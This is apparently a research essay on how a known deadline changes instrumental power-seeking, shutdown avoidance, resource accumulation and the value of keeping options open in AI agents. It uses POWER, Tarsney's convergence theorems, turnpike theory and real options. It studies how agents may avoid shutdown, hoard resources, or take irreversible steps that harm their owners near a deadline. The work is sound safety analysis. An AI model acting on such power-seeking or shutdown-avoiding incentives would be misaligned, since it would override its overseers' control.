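However, if an agent gives up nothing by keeping its options open, a known deadline doesn't weaken its tendency to do so. Suppose an agent can either shut down for its remaining h steps or settle immediately in any of k other states, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent does better by avoiding shutdown under k/(k + 1) of reward functions, whether it has one step left or a million.

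### POWER with h steps left

We can also recompute POWER itself by averaging over the steps that remain:

POWER(s, h) = E[ V(s, h) ] / h

Here V(s, h) is the largest total reward the agent can collect over its next h steps, and E averages over reward functions as before. With uniform rewards, POWER is still 1/2 at shutdown and 2/3 in the lower state of the right room, for every h. In the lower state of the left room, POWER is 7/12 for even h and 7/12 + 1/(12h) for odd h, so it is 2/3 with one step left.

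Unlike POWER at γ = 1, this version can rise when the agent improves its position, because travel uses up remaining time. On a three-by-three grid where the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, an agent with one step left can choose among five cells from the centre and three from a corner, so its POWER is 5/6 in the centre and 3/4 in the corner. As h grows, both approach 9/10, the average of the best of nine draws. More generally, if an agent can walk between two cells in m steps, their POWER differs by at most m/h, since the agent gives up at most m rewards of 1 by walking. The centre is two steps from a corner, so with a hundred steps left, being in the centre instead is worth at most 0.02 per step.

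Because this measure is an average per step, we should use it only to compare states with the same h. An agent in the right room with five steps left has more POWER than an agent that is shut down with twenty steps left, but its expected total reward is only 3.3, compared with 10 for the agent that is shut down.

### A detour that leads to more options

When an agent has to spend time to gain options, usually neither list of visits contains a copy of the other, so we have to calculate. Suppose an agent with h steps left can either stay where it is and earn x per step, or spend d steps earning nothing to reach k other situations, settle in the best one, and earn y per step from then on. Each situation's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the rewards before it chooses.

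Staying earns hx and the detour earns (h − d)y, as long as h is at least d. The detour is therefore better if

x < (1 − d/h) · y

Because x is uniform, the chance that it falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number. The average of y, the best of k draws, is k/(k + 1). So

share of reward functions favouring the detour = (1 − d/h) · k/(k + 1)

Counting options alone would give k/(k + 1), and 1 − d/h is the fraction of the remaining time that the agent has left after the detour. At γ = 1, only the count matters, so with nine options the share would be 9/10 even if the detour took a million steps.

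At the *break-even horizon*, the detour just repays its cost. On average the detour earns (h − d) · k/(k + 1) and staying earns h/2, and these are equal when

h = 2dk/(k − 1)

For nine options and a detour of five steps, the break-even horizon is 11.25 steps, so the detour is worthwhile on average only if the agent has at least 12 steps left. With two options the horizon is 20 steps, and with three it is 15. Adding more options can't bring it below 10 steps, twice the length of the detour, so an agent with less time than that loses more than it gains on average by taking the detour, however many options it leads to.

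An agent that never stops and has discount factor γ assigns a value of x/(1 − γ) to staying and γ^d · y/(1 − γ) to the detour, so the share favouring the detour is γ^d · k/(k + 1). With the same nine options and five steps, the detour is better on average if γ is above about 0.889, which corresponds to an effective horizon of nine steps. The table compares a known stop h steps away with a discount factor that has an effective horizon of h.

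| h | Share favouring the detour, known stop | γ with the same effective horizon | Share favouring the detour, undying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.855 | 0.99 | 0.856 |
| 20 | 0.675 | 0.95 | 0.696 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.295 |

A discount factor approximates a known stop well when the horizon is long. At ten steps, the two models give different predictions for what most agents would do, and at five, the discounted model predicts that nearly three in ten would take a detour that can't earn them anything. With γ = 0.95, the share of agents that take the detour is 0.696 no matter when they reach it, whereas an agent with a known stop might take the detour with 20 steps left and refuse an identical one with ten left.

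The average can also be misleading for a particular agent. If we know x and y, and y is larger, the agent should take the detour only when h is above dy/(y − x). For a given y, an agent that is already doing well therefore needs more time to justify looking for something better. With y = 0.9 and a detour of five steps, the threshold is about 6.4 steps if x is 0.2 and 45 steps if x is 0.8.

POWER gives a slightly different answer from the break-even formula. With 11 steps left, the first step of the detour leads to a POWER of 0.54 and staying leads to 0.5, so the detour is a power-seeking action. Yet the detour is better under only 49% of reward functions. POWER measures only what the agent can earn after the present step, so it leaves out the reward the agent gives up during that step.

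These numbers depend strongly on two assumptions. The first is that the agent earns no reward during the detour. If each step of the detour earned 1/2 on average, as a random situation does, the detour would be worth taking on average for any h above d. The second is that a situation's reward stays the same over time. If we added a clock to Turner and colleagues' model and drew a separate reward for every pair (s, h), the same room might be worth 0.9 with ten steps left and 0.1 with nine. Good and bad draws would then largely cancel over a long stay, and the best of nine options would be only a little better than the rest. If the agent still had to settle in one of them, the break-even horizon would rise from 11.25 to about 39 steps, using a normal approximation. An analyst who adds a clock therefore has to decide whether the agent's goals concern situations or situations at particular times.

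### What we can predict without a distribution of rewards

The detour formula assumes uniform rewards. Tarsney asks how much we can predict when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. He works with finite decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to one of a finite set of outcomes. These trees suit a known deadline because an agent with h steps left faces a tree at most h choices deep.

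A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each choice in the tree. Each strategy produces a probability distribution over outcomes, which Tarsney calls a lottery. The lotteries available from a point in the tree represent everything the agent could still bring about from there, and more power means a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney's "random agent" gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximizes expected utility. He places three conditions on the distribution its utilities are drawn from: it doesn't favour one outcome over another, it doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and it gives zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally. He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between two branches. Power is *weakly* convergent if, for every distribution that meets the conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to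 choose the more powerful branch as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the more powerful branch, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent always does so with probability 1.

Whether power passes these tests depends on what makes one set of lotteries wider than another.

| Definition | Branch A is more powerful than branch B if | Strongest convergence |
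|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A satisfies inclusion once we relabel B's outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A satisfies interiority once we relabel B's outcomes | Strict |

Permuted inclusion is the closest to the "copies" of Turner and colleagues. Tarsney uses a choice among lotteries over three outcomes to show why it supports only weak convergence. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the two lower ones, so going down offers more power by this measure. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, an agent with the opposite preference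 goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely.

Inclusion and interiority support stronger predictions but rarely apply, because most real choices rule out something that the alternative would have allowed. Tarsney proves that any definition of power that ranks every pair of trees will sometimes fail to predict what a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of control. In one branch, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and leave the rest equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. With ten outcomes, an easy-to-please agent that values nine of them at 1 and the other at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 by eliminating the bad outcome and only 11/12 by boosting a good one. A hard-to-please agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/9 by eliminating an outcome it doesn't value and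 1/4 by boosting its favourite. Distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions can make either type almost certain, so we can't say which branch offers more power without knowing something about the agent.

The same problem affects the break-even horizon. Suppose each situation in the detour example is worth either 1 or 0 per step, with nine options and five steps of travel as before. If only one situation in ten is worth 1, the detour is better on average from 6 steps on. If nine in ten are worth 1, the agent's current situation is probably already worth 1, and the detour is better on average only above about 50 steps. The shares of agents that do better with the detour or by staying also stop depending on the number of steps left, h, once h is above 5. In the one-in-ten case, 55% do better with the detour, 10% do better staying and the rest are indifferent. In the nine-in-ten case, 10% do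 better with the detour and 90% staying. The figure of 11.25 steps therefore applies only to uniform rewards, and an analyst should check how demanding the agent is before using it.

Tarsney's theorems apply most directly to agents that receive a score at the end. If reward accumulates step by step, a history that includes the detour can total at most h − d, while one without it can total h. We can't swap their utilities, so his condition that no outcome is favoured fails. With a score at the end, the agent that makes the detour loses time but no reward. Under his conditions, if utilities almost never tie, k/(k + 1) of random agents favour the detour as long as they have enough time to reach the options.

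### Near-absolute power

Tarsney finds power much more predictive in one case, that of *absolute power*, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no other position offers it a higher expected utility. Because expected utility changes smoothly as the set of available lotteries changes, near-absolute power is almost as attractive. He expects most agents to be tempted by it unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very serious downsides. If even the most powerful agents can't come close to absolute power, as in the present human world, he thinks we can predict relatively little from the fact that power is generally useful.

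When an agent knows when it will stop, time is one of those costs. In the detour example, we can model absolute power simply by letting the number of options, k, grow without limit. The share of agents favouring the detour then approaches 1 − d/h. Almost every agent would want such power if getting it took a small fraction of the remaining time, but only half would if it took half that time.

Tarsney leaves calculations with uniform utilities to future research, and says it would be most interesting to know how often an agent would seek power with a limited chance of success and a high cost of failure. We can extend the detour example to cover this. Suppose the detour succeeds with probability q, and an agent that fails earns nothing for the rest of its run. The share favouring the attempt becomes

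q · (1 − d/h) · k/(k + 1)

With nine options, five steps of travel and an even chance of success (q = 0.5), the share is 0.34 at h = 20. The break-even horizon rises from 11.25 steps at q = 1 to about 19 at q = 0.75. At or below q = 5/9, the agent does worse on average by making the attempt, however much time it has. A longer horizon makes the travel time matter less, but the agent also loses more if it fails.

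This calculation assumes that agents care only about outcomes. Tarsney points out that an agent might also dislike seeking power in itself. If we allow for this aversion, which could be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent, though he thinks weak and strict convergence might survive.

### An experiment with a death state

A reader asked Harris whether babies would count as more powerful than adults, since life is finite and every decision rules something out. Harris thought the reasoning was right. In reply, he proposed his experiment with an inescapable "death" state after N turns, which he expected to be easy to do.

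Tarsney's definitions support the reader's conclusion. The lotteries available at a choice include all the lotteries on every branch, so an agent can only keep or lose lotteries by choosing. It can gain them only when a chance event turns out well. A vending agent that installs a second machine doesn't gain any, because it could already bring about everything the second machine allows. An agent that seeks power in this sense chooses the branch on which it loses least. POWER can still rise along the way, because it is an average per step and the agent may have finished paying for its investment.

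Nobody appears to have published results from Harris's experiment. Gladstone AI released the necessary software, POWERplay, in 2022, and suggested that a graduate student with some Python experience should be able to start reproducing the earlier experiments within an hour.

Anyone who runs it will need to handle the death state's own reward carefully. If that reward is a random draw like any other, the POWER of a cell with h turns left is

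(1 − γ^h) · (average reward before death) + γ^h · 1/2

where the average gives earlier rewards more weight, as γ requires. With γ = 0.99 and 20 turns left, only 18% of the measure reflects what the agent can do while it is alive. As γ approaches 1, every cell's POWER approaches 1/2, as the clock argument predicts. To recover POWER(s, h), the experimenter can set the death state's reward to zero, divide by 1 − γ^h and let γ approach 1. The rewards should also belong to cells and not to pairs of cell and turn, or the agent will have a different goal on every turn.

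With a death state, the recalculated measure predicts that the patterns Harris and Suo found at low and high γ should both appear within a single life. With many turns left, the central cells should have the most POWER. On the last turn, POWER should depend only on how many cells the agent can reach in one move, so junctions with the same number of exits should have equal POWER.

Harris also suggested plotting POWER along an agent's path. He expected it to rise as the agent moved to central positions and then fall as the agent headed for its objective, ending at zero for an agent that maximises one thing, although POWER can't fall below 1/2 with independent uniform rewards. The same rise and fall could happen without a deadline, so the experimenter would have to run the same reward functions with and without the death state and measure how much earlier the agent stops moving to central positions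 when the death state is present.

In a separate online discussion, a commenter predicted that most agents with random goals would gain power early in a long game and use it later. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" of this. In the detour example, the prediction would be right for most agents with uniform rewards if they reached the detour with at least 12 steps left. It would be wrong for agents that are easy to please, since 90% of them would stay where they were however long the game lasted.

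## Finding the point at which gathering resources stops paying

The detour in the last section improves the agent's position only once, but an agent that gathers resources such as money and machines early can use them to gather more. If it knows its deadline, it has to decide when to stop gathering resources and start using them for its goal.

### When to stop reinvesting

Suppose an agent has a stock K that yields ρK at each step. It can take the yield as reward or add it to the stock, but it can't take the stock itself. Let v(h) be the total reward that one unit of stock is worth with h steps left. The unit yields ρ, which the agent either takes now or turns into ρ new units, each worth v(h − 1). Backward induction gives

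v(0) = 0

v(h) = max[ ρ + v(h − 1), (1 + ρ) · v(h − 1) ]

Reinvesting is better when v(h − 1) is above 1, because a new unit of stock then earns more than the unit of reward the agent gives up for it. Close to the stop, the agent takes its whole yield as reward, so v(h) = ρh, which reaches 1 when h = 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the agent takes its whole yield when 10 or fewer steps remain, does equally well either way at 11, and reinvests everything at 12 or more.

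*Notes on Optimal Control Theory* (Calogero, 2020) solves the same problem in continuous time for a factory that can sell its output or use it to expand. If we rescale that solution, the factory should reinvest all its output until the time remaining is exactly 1/ρ, then sell all its output from that point on. Before the switch, an extra unit of stock is worth e^(ρh − 1) when time h remains. The table gives the worth of one unit for ρ = 0.1.

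| Steps left (h) | Never reinvesting | Best plan, separate steps | Best plan, continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 45.3 | 54.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.59 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An agent that starts with one unit and 50 steps can therefore earn about 54.6 in continuous time, or 45.3 if it acts in separate steps, compared with 5 if it never reinvests. With 10 steps or fewer, reinvesting never increases its total earnings.

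Compounding makes early investment far more valuable, but it doesn't change when investment should end. The last unit worth buying has no time to produce further worthwhile units, so it only has to earn back its own cost. The break-even horizon is therefore the payback time, 1/ρ, plus the step the agent spends investing. For example, the vending agent's second machine pays for itself in one day, so its break-even horizon is two days.

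The size of the stock doesn't matter either. Every unit is worth the same, so a rich agent and a poor one switch at the same time. Both keep what they have gathered, so an agent that has stopped seeking power because of its deadline may still be at its most powerful. In the 50-step example, the agent holds about 45 units throughout its last ten steps, more than at any earlier time.

As in the earlier examples, no discount factor can reproduce this switch. With ρ = 0.1, an agent with no deadline always takes its yield if its effective horizon is below 11 steps, but if the horizon is longer, it reinvests forever and never collects anything.

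Some resources are useful because they help produce other resources. Calogero also describes an economy in which one sector makes investment goods, the other makes consumer goods, and a planner can use the investment goods to enlarge either sector. If investment goods add to capacity at rate α, the planner should enlarge the investment sector until the time left is 2/α, then enlarge the consumer sector. With α = 0.1, the switch comes 20 steps before the deadline. So an agent should stop building factories that make machines well before it stops adding machines. Investment goods have no other use in this economy, so the planner keeps enlarging the consumer sector until the deadline.

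### The turnpike theorem

In the reinvestment example, the stock can grow without limit at the same rate. But most resources have diminishing returns, so an agent with a long life tends to bring its stock to some efficient level and hold it there. Economists call this the turnpike property. Ramsey and von Neumann observed the pattern before Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named it in 1958.

*Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) reprints the original explanation of the turnpike idea. A driver on a short trip may do best to stay on minor roads. If the trip is long enough, the highway is the better route, even though it adds some distance at each end. In the 1958 model, the highway stood for the mix of capital goods that grows fastest. A planner who wanted a different mix at the end should still keep to the fastest-growing mix for most of the time and convert it late.

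*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) describes an investor who puts x into a company and gets back 5x^0.34 one period later, including the original investment. The investor spends part of this and reinvests the rest, and the satisfaction from each period's spending is the logarithm of the amount spent. Grüne plots the best plans for horizons of 5, 7 and so on up to 19 periods. In these plans, investment approaches about 2.2344, stays near it and ends at zero. Longer plans spend more periods near 2.2344, but the number of periods away from it stays the same.

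We can solve this example exactly by backward induction. Far from the stop, the investor reinvests 34% of each return. With four periods left the share is 33.1%, then it falls to 31.3%, 25.4% and finally zero. In the last five periods of a long run, the investor invests 2.21, 2.17, 2.04, 1.62 and 0. Apart from the last period, the gap from 2.2344 shrinks by about two thirds with each extra period before the stop.

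Trélat and Zuazua prove a general result of this kind for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs that meet a controllability condition. If T is the length of the run and t is the present time, the distance from the turnpike is at most

C · (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t)))

The constant ν is positive and does not depend on T. C depends on how far the starting and final states are from the turnpike. The first term is the effect of the start, which fades as the run goes on. The second is the effect of the stop, where T − t is the remaining horizon h. A distant deadline therefore has almost no effect on the best action, but the effect grows exponentially as the deadline approaches.

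QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Model*, a worked lecture on a standard growth model, combines a deadline with a discount factor. A planner with a discount factor of 0.95 manages a capital stock K, which produces K^0.33 per period and loses 2% to wear. The steady level of capital is 9.58. The planner starts with a third of that, builds capital towards the steady level, holds it nearby and runs it down to zero at the end. As the horizon lengthens from 25 periods to 250, capital stays close to the steady level for longer.

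The turnpike is the steady level of capital where an extra unit produces just enough to cover wear and discounting, so it is higher for a planner who discounts the future less. By the same formula, a planner with no discounting would aim for about 65.6. The deadline determines whether the planner has time to reach the turnpike and, if so, when to leave it.

*The Discrete Nerlove-Arrow Model* (Artzrouni and Cassagnard, 2010) shows how a plan can be too short to reach the turnpike. A firm buys capital, such as customers' goodwill, which decays by 30% per period. With eight periods and a starting stock of 3, the firm should raise the stock to 7.66 at once and hold it there for four periods. It should then let the stock fall to 6.36 and buy nothing more. With only three periods, the paper's formulas give a single purchase that raises the stock to about 3.8, after which it decays.

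Durable resources can make a deadline's effect on an agent harder to notice. Artzrouni and Cassagnard find that if capital decays slowly enough, the best plan is to buy it once, at the start, or never. An agent that buys nothing in its last hundred steps may already have what it needs, rather than be responding to the deadline.

### Requiring a minimum final stock

A developer might require the agent to leave some resources behind. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* compares several paths that start with the same capital and must reach a given minimum by the deadline. A path that ends above the minimum is wasteful, because the planner could have consumed more along the way. Groth's *Optimal capital accumulation* (2016) also derives that the best plan ends with exactly the required minimum, as long as extra consumption has any value.

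Requiring the planner to finish with a set amount of capital changes the end of the run far more than the middle. In one of QuantEcon's 130-period runs, the planner must end with the steady level of capital. It builds up to that level as before but has no reason to draw the stock down afterwards.

If the agent can't consume its stock, a modest requirement to leave some behind at the end may change nothing. The agent with 50 steps and ρ = 0.1 finishes with about 45 units anyway. If it must leave 60, it has to reinvest for 43 steps instead of 40, and its total reward falls from 45.3 to about 42.2.

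### A precedent for instrumental convergence

Turner and colleagues cite a 1976 article on turnpike theory by the economist Lionel McKenzie as earlier work on convergent behaviour. In the 1958 version of the theory, which is a close match, planners who want different final mixes of goods follow nearly the same path for most of a long run, because the fastest way to grow is useful to all of them. Their paths diverge only near the end, when they convert their stocks into the goods they want. If an AI agent behaves like this, we learn more about its goal from its last steps than from the long middle of its run.

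But the turnpike depends on what the agent is rewarded for at each step, so the theory doesn't show that agents with different goals all accumulate as much as they can. In Grüne's second example, the task is to keep an unstable system within bounds using as little effort as possible, and the best plan keeps the system near zero. Near the end, the controller switches off because the system no longer has time to leave its bounds. An AI agent with a similar task might neglect maintenance just before it is due to stop.

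An agent can also start with too many resources. Groth notes that a planner whose capital is above the turnpike should begin by running it down. Giving up resources early is part of the best long-term plan for such an agent, so it isn't evidence that the agent has no interest in power.

There may also be more than one turnpike. *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) concludes that, without the usual assumptions, a single global turnpike generally doesn't exist. Agents with different starting resources can settle at different levels, and in some cases there is no steady level that all the best plans approach. We therefore can't assume that a rich agent and a poor one with the same goal will end up behaving alike.

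### Scores that count final holdings

So far the stock has been worthless after the last step. Suppose instead that each unit left at the end adds c to the agent's score. Then v(0) = c, and reinvesting pays when

h > 1 + (1 − c)/ρ

With ρ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the agent reinvests until 7 steps remain instead of 12. With c = 0.85, it reinvests until 3 steps remain. If c is above 1, it reinvests on every step, including the last.

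Business simulations for language models differ in what they count toward the final score. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 counts only the final money balance. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) adds up the bank account, the platform wallet and payments still in escrow, and gives no credit for unsold goods. *Business Arena* (2026) counts inventory at 85% and subtracts debts. *CEO Arena* (2026), which runs for 500 simulated days, adds the liquidation value of inventory to final cash. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents maximise net income over 90 simulated days, so the incentive to buy late depends on how the accounts treat unsold coffee.

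The value assigned to unsold goods can change what an agent should do in its last days. Suppose it can buy goods for 1 and might sell them for 1.3 before the stop. If unsold goods count as worthless, it should buy only if the chance of a sale is above 77%, but if they count at 85% of cost, the chance only needs to be above 33%.

The analyst also has to ask which resource the score counts. An agent scored on cash has a reason to gather cash until the last step, but before then it should stop buying machines and sell any it can. Its bank balance would keep growing to the end even as its purchases wound down.

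### Resources that pay back quickly

The second exception needs no change to the score. If a resource costs C in lost reward, starts to pay after d steps, pays r per step and adds S to the final score, it is worth acquiring when

h > d + (C − S)/r

| Resource | C | d | r | S | Worth acquiring with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock with ρ = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 12 or more steps left |
| The same stock, counted at 85% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 3 or more |
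| Second vending machine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 or more |
| A machine that earns 5 a day | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 or more |
| A free resource that pays at once | 0 | 0 | any | 0 | 1 or more |

As the deadline approaches, the agent should give up slow investments first and quick ones last. A deadline therefore changes which resources an agent seeks before it removes the incentive to seek any. An agent that has abandoned a long project may still seek a password that it could use on the next step.

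These thresholds don't apply to a goal that pays only on completion.

### Telling the cases apart

An analyst should first read the scoring rule and estimate each resource's payback time. If the scoring rule is unknown, the analyst can run the agent several times from the same state, changing one condition at a time. The table gives each change's predicted effect on the agent's last purchase, assuming the agent acts optimally and knows about the change.

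| Case | Stop comes 20 steps later | Final holdings count for nothing | Resource takes 5 steps longer to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow payback, holdings not counted | 20 steps later | No change | 5 steps earlier |
| Holdings counted at more than their cost | Still on the last step | Earlier, by the payback time | No change |
| Quick payback, holdings not counted | 20 steps later, still near the stop | No change | 5 steps earlier |

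If an agent keeps buying slow resources until the end under all three changes, neither exception explains its behaviour. It may not be tracking the time, or it may care about what happens after it stops.

One run is rarely enough to identify the case, because small mistakes in the agent's timing reduce its reward very little. In the 50-step example, an agent that switches with 13 or 8 steps left still gets more than 96% of the maximum. Artzrouni and Cassagnard found similar results in their eight-period example, where a firm that spent 30% too much in every period still got 99.1% of the best payoff and one that spent 30% too little got 98.8%. Training on total reward would do little to correct such errors, so the analyst should compare average purchase times over many runs and expect them to be only roughly optimal.

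## Pricing the option to wait as the deadline nears

The agents in the reinvestment and turnpike examples knew what each purchase would earn. An agent that doesn't know may do better to wait until it has learned more, especially before an irreversible act, since it can still act later. Economists value this kind of waiting using the theory of *real options*, which applies the mathematics of stock options to decisions such as building a factory.

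### An irreversible act gives up the chance to learn

The example of land that can be preserved or irreversibly developed goes back to 1974. That year Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will develop the land too readily. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, made this mistake.

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) give the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would permanently damage the park, but a government that waits can always build it later. They conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain amount, which they calculate.

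Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth $386 today. The firm loses a year of sales by waiting, but if the price falls, it avoids paying $800 for a factory worth $550.

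Pindyck says that a firm "kills" its option to wait when it invests, and should count the lost option as part of the cost. If the firm had to build now or never, it would have no option to lose and should build now. He points out that irreversibility has less effect on the decision when a firm has little time to delay, for example because its patent or mineral lease is about to expire. An agent nearing a known stop is in the same position.

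An agent gains from waiting only if the news turns out to be bad, because after good news it does what it would have done anyway, only later. Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda, in *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, credit this "bad news principle" to the economist Ben Bernanke.

### How option value differs from POWER

POWER and option value both measure a benefit of flexibility, but they differ in who is uncertain. POWER averages over goals because the analyst is unsure of the agent's goal, though the agent is assumed to know it. Option value requires the agent itself to be uncertain, either about the world or about what it should want.

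Fisher's formula for option value, E[max] − max E, has two terms, and POWER uses only the first. If an agent already knows everything relevant to its choice, the two terms are equal and its option value is zero, however much POWER it has. For example, a vending agent that knows the weather for the whole year gains nothing by waiting to order drinks or soup. An analyst who doesn't know the agent's goal could still find that the agent's position gives it a lot of POWER.

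POWER and option value differ most clearly on the last step. On the three-by-three grid, an agent with one step left still has more POWER in the centre than in a corner, but its option value is zero in both places because it has no later choice in which to use new information.

### A contract the agent can't cancel

Suppose the vending agent can sign a supply contract that it can't cancel. With probability 0.8, the contract adds 1 to its profit on every remaining day, including today. Otherwise it subtracts 1 on each of those days. If the agent waits a day, it finds out which.

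Signing at once is worth 0.8h − 0.2h = 0.6h on average. An agent that waits a day signs only if the news is good, and it then has h − 1 days left, so waiting is worth 0.8(h − 1) on average.

| Days left (h) | Sign at once | Wait a day | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Sign |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Sign |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Sign |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Either |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | Wait |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 | Wait |
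| 100 | 60.0 | 79.2 | Wait |

By waiting, the agent avoids an average loss of 0.2h from a bad contract but gives up an average of 0.8 from the first day of a good one. Only the avoided loss depends on the time left. More generally, if the contract is good with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, and the news takes m days, waiting is better when

h > pm/(1 − p)

An agent that is 90% sure of the contract should wait a day for the news only if it has more than 9 days left, and an agent that is 99% sure should wait only if it has more than 99 days left.

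A closer deadline weakens the agent's reason to stay flexible, and so its reason to avoid irreversible acts. With five days left, the agent would wait and never sign a bad contract, but with three days left it would sign at once and be wrong one time in five. The lower value of power near the deadline therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent becomes more cautious.

The agent also has less to lose as the deadline nears. It loses 100 if it signs a bad contract with 100 days left, but only 3 if it signs with three days left. If the contract binds the machine's owner for ten years, however, the owner's loss hardly shrinks over that time, and an agent that ignores everything after it stops will consider only its own loss.

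### When the news may not come

The agent may not know when it will learn whether the contract is good. Suppose that each day of waiting brings the news with probability s. Close to the break-even point, the agent compares signing today with waiting one day and then signing unless it has received bad news. Waiting is better when

h > 1 + 3/s

If the news is certain to come after a day, s is 1 and the break-even horizon is 4 days, as before. It is 7 days if s is 0.5 and 31 days if s is 0.1. When information arrives slowly, a deadline can make an agent stop waiting long before the end.

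With 50 days left and s = 0.1, the agent should wait for 19 days, which leaves 31. There is a 14% chance that it will have heard nothing by then. If so, it should sign no later than the next day. An observer would see the agent hold back for weeks and then suddenly take an irreversible step without new evidence, although the agent would have planned this from the start.

### Two meanings of option value

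Economists use "option value" for two different amounts. The *quasi-option value* is what the news is worth to an agent that has already decided to wait. The other, which Dixit and Pindyck popularised in a 1994 book, is how much better off the agent is for being able to wait and learn. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains that the two differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent.

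In the contract example, an agent that waited but learned nothing could still sign a day later, which would be worth 0.6(h − 1). Traeger calls this the simple option value. The news raises the total to 0.8(h − 1), so the quasi-option value is 0.2(h − 1). Traeger's rule is that the agent should act now only if

value of acting now > quasi-option value + simple option value

The left side is 0.6h and the right side is 0.8(h − 1), so we again find they are equal at four days.

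With ten days left, the quasi-option value is 1.8 and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 1.2. With three days left, the quasi-option value is 0.4, but Dixit and Pindyck's option value is zero because the agent does better by signing at once. In this example, the quasi-option value stays positive until the last day, although the agent no longer has a reason to wait once four days are left. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't show that the agent should wait.

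### How good an act must look

In the contract example, one piece of news resolves the agent's uncertainty, but in many decisions information keeps arriving and the agent can keep waiting for more. The *exercise threshold* is how good an irreversible action must look before taking it now beats waiting.

McDonald and Siegel study an agent that can pay a cost I, at any time, for a project with present value V. The agent knows V today, but V changes randomly, with an annual percentage standard deviation of σ. Pindyck solves the same problem, using r for the discount rate and δ for the share of the project's value that the agent gives up each year it waits.

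If the option never expires, its value F depends only on V. An agent that holds the option for a short time should expect a return of r on it, which gives the equation

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

The solution has the form F = aV^β, where β is the root above 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

At the threshold V*, the option must be worth exactly what the agent gets by acting, so F(V*) = V* − I. The two values must also have the same slope there, so F′(V*) = 1, or the agent could do better by acting at a different point. Dividing one condition by the other gives V*/β = V* − I, and therefore

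V* = β/(β − 1) · I

With r and δ both at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the agent should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel found the same threshold whenever the project's value has no expected growth and r equals σ². They repeat in the published version (1986) that waiting until benefits are twice the cost can be optimal under reasonable assumptions.

Pindyck shows that the threshold for investing rises with uncertainty (σ) and falls as the return forgone by waiting (δ) increases. By his formula, the threshold is about 2.8 times the cost of the investment if σ is 30%, and about 1.4 times the cost if σ is 20% and δ is 8%.

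### How the threshold falls as expiry nears

McDonald and Siegel leave out the case where the option expires on a known date, because it usually has no exact formula. They do give the threshold for the last day, when the agent can no longer wait and so should act if the project is worth more than its cost.

Before that, the threshold can only fall as time passes, as long as the cost stays the same. An agent with more time can follow any plan open to an agent with less, so its option is worth at least as much and it should set a threshold at least as high. Grasselli (2011) proves a similar result in *Getting Real with Real Options* for risk-averse investors when the cost grows at the interest rate.

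The table gives approximate thresholds from a numerical solution, with r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%.

| Time until the option expires | Threshold, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 2 |
| 10 years | 1.85 |
| 5 years | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.25 |
| None | 1 |

The premium over cost that the agent demands falls mostly late, as the deadline nears. With ten years left, it is still 85% of what the agent would demand with unlimited time. With a year left, it is about 40%. Grasselli warns that the perpetual formula is a poor approximation for options lasting only a couple of years.

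A random expiry date again works like a higher discount rate, so the threshold stays constant for as long as the option survives. If the chance of expiry is 10% a year, the option lasts ten years on average and the threshold is about 1.46 times the cost. An agent that knows it has exactly ten years should start with a much higher threshold, which falls below 1.46 times the cost only when about a year remains.

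The agent's behaviour also depends on what it loses by waiting. Just before expiry, an agent that waits loses value at the rate δV and saves interest on the cost at the rate rI. It should therefore act early only if V is above both I and (r/δ)I. *A unified approach to determining the early exercise boundary position at expiry* (2010) derives this kind of limiting threshold for a general class of options. If r equals δ, the threshold falls smoothly to I. If δ is half of r, the threshold stays above 2I until the last moment and then drops to I.

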